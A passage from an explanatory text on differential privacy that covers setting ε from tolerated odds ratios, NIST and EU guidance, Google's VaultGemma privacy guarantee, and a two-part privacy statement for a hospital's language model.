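Cummings and colleagues suggest doing this analysis within the framework of the standard US guide to assessing IT risks, which defines risk by how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The list of attacks helps to estimate the likelihood, and ε is one of the controls for reducing it.

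### Setting ε from tolerated odds

*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) starts from a limit on how much an adversary may learn and works back to ε. It compares the adversary's odds that someone has a sensitive condition when that person's record is in the data with the odds when it isn't. The first odds divided by the second give an *odds ratio*.

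The ratio may be far from 1 before any release, because taking part in a study can be revealing in itself. Call this starting ratio P. If the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 under add/remove adjacency, the ratio R after the release satisfies

e^(−2ε) · P ≤ R ≤ e^(2ε) · P.

The factor of 2 appears because the adversary compares a record with the condition to one without it, which amounts to replacing a record.

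The data holder then chooses an *odds risk profile* B(P), the largest factor by which the release may raise the ratio for each possible P. Each value of P allows an ε of ½ ln B(P), and the data holder uses the smallest ε. The table gives some values from Pathiraja and Reiter's example profile.

| Starting odds ratio P | Largest tolerated factor B(P) | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.15 |
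| 0.5 | 7 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 or more | 5 | 0.80 |

The profile is lenient at low P because a tenfold rise in the ratio from 0.1 brings it only to 1, where taking part does not change the odds. At high P, the adversary already holds a strong belief, which the release would hardly change.

Pathiraja and Reiter apply the profile to the design of a genetic study of Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, with 1,095 participants. In their version, 547 participants have the disease, 547 don't, and the last is equally likely to have it or not. Anyone who knows that a person took part should therefore put that person's chance of having the disease at 50%, compared with about 0.125% in the general population. An adversary who knows both figures has P ≈ 800, which allows ε = 0.80. An adversary who wrongly assumes that half the population has the disease has P = 1, which allows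 only ε = 0.347.

The smaller value, 0.347, satisfies the profile for every adversary. Pathiraja and Reiter suggest rounding it to 0.35 or 0.30, but 0.35 slightly exceeds the limit, so 0.30 is the safe choice. At 0.347, an adversary who knows that someone took part and is initially 50% sure that the person has the disease can become at most 67% sure.

Only the lowest point of the profile affects the result. The data holder could draw the rest of the curve differently and still get ε = 0.347. A larger ε would require ruling out adversaries near P = 1, which is another assumption the data holder can only hope is true. The method is therefore a way of choosing a worst-case ε, and it is useful in practice because people who don't work with ε can discuss odds instead.

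The method also assumes that the target's presence and diagnosis don't affect the adversary's beliefs about everyone else. Pathiraja and Reiter acknowledge that this assumption can fail in a small dataset or when records are linked. Because the method requires δ = 0, it doesn't yet cover DP-SGD, and few neural networks could meet such a profile even if it did. Accurate private CIFAR-10 models need an ε of about 8, at which the data holder would have to tolerate a factor of e^16, or about nine million.

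### What official guidance asks for

NIST published the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to NIST, it is clearer and easier to use than the draft.

The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid. ε and the privacy unit are at the top. The algorithm, its correct implementation and the security of the system are in the middle. Access control, the threat model and the way the organisation collects data are at the bottom. Each part depends on those below it, so anyone assessing a guarantee has to check them all. In the draft, a threat model states whom the organisation trusts and whom it should treat as malicious.

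Most research on differential privacy assumes the *central model*, in which people give their data to a trusted curator. A hospital fits this model well because it already holds its patients' notes. But if the hospital fears that somebody might break into the server, NIST advises changing the system's design, because noise in the released model doesn't protect the stored data.

NIST leaves the balance between privacy and usefulness to each organisation. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, says there is "no simple answer" and that the question comes up with every use. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST advises organisations to document their parameters and the reasons for them. The draft guidelines are intended as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe parameters and let outsiders certify a system.

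The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a test that resembles a relaxed threat model. Data is anonymous only if nobody could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risks of someone extracting the training data from the model and of someone obtaining it through prompts are both insignificant.

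The test concerns what attackers are likely to do, so unless ε is small, the hospital needs evidence from attacks as well as ε, and the answer can change as attacks improve. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice added, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data stripped of names may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could identify the people in it. The same model could therefore be personal data for a clinic with its own patient list but not for a software company that receives it.

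### What Google states about VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it calls the most capable in the world to be trained with differential privacy. The model has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words.

This is an ordinary worst-case guarantee, so someone who starts from even odds about whether a given sequence was in the training data can be right at most 88% of the time. The earlier problem of patients with several notes applies here too. If the hospital also protected individual sequences, a patient whose 14 notes filled 14 sequences would have a guarantee of only ε = 28, with a larger δ. Google acknowledges that the model can learn facts that appear in many sequences, and says that protecting each user would be better where the trainer can tell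 whose data is whose.

Google also prompted the model with passages from its training data and detected no memorisation. This test gives some evidence about attackers who can only send prompts, for whom ε provides no separate bound.

A reader also needs to know how the trainer drew the batches and what number it divided the noisy sum by. Wang and colleagues found that a published ε can understate the leakage if the analysis ignores this division, though they didn't audit VaultGemma.

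### A two-part statement for the hospital

Kaissis and colleagues propose a "privacy certificate" with two parts. The first gives the risk from the worst-case adversary, for when no limits on the adversary can be assumed. The second gives the risk under whichever relaxed threat model fits how the organisation trained the model.

Suppose the hospital trains its model with DP-SGD, treats all of a patient's notes as one record, and calculates an effect size of about 1 for the whole run under add/remove adjacency. Its statement could begin as follows.

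- *Guarantee:* ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for everything the hospital holds about one patient. It covers an attacker who knows the method, every other patient's notes and the noisy result of every training step.
- *Membership:* an attacker who wrongly accuses 5% of the patients outside the training data can identify at most 26% of those in it. At 0.1% wrong accusations, the limit is 1.8%.
- *Diagnosis:* an attacker who thinks two diagnoses equally likely can pick the right one at most 84% of the time.

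Nanayakkara and Hullman report that many people find absolute chances like these more natural than the relative risk that ε measures. The second part lists each limit on the attacker separately.

| Limit on the attacker | Basis | What the hospital can state |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the final model | Enforced | Same proven limits, plus the result of the hospital's own audit |
| Can only send prompts | Enforced while the hospital hosts the model | Same proven limits, plus how often the model repeats a patient's notes when prompted with an appointment reminder |
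| Has no other patient's notes | Hoped for | Same proven limits for a large network |
| Doesn't have the target's notes | Hoped for | At most 17% identified at 5% wrong accusations, under further conditions |
| Has ten equally likely diagnoses to choose from | Hoped for | Right at most 39% of the time |
| Knows nothing about a four-digit key-box code | Hoped for | Right at most 0.33% of the time |

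The last two rows use the bound in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, and they still hold if the attacker has every other patient's notes. They fail only if the attacker can rule out some of the possibilities. For each audit, the hospital should report the attack, the number of models and the confidence level.

The 17% row is the most likely to mislead, because it comes from a single release of one number and doesn't cover the billing clerk. The hospital should leave this row out unless it can name a real attacker who has every other patient's notes but knows nothing about the target.

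The hospital should choose its noise level using the first part of the statement, because noise chosen using the second part would protect patients less if a hoped-for assumption failed. It should also date the statement. Training a second model on the same patients with the same effect size would raise the 26% limit to 41%, and the hospital would have to check again whether each hoped-for assumption was still true before releasing that model.
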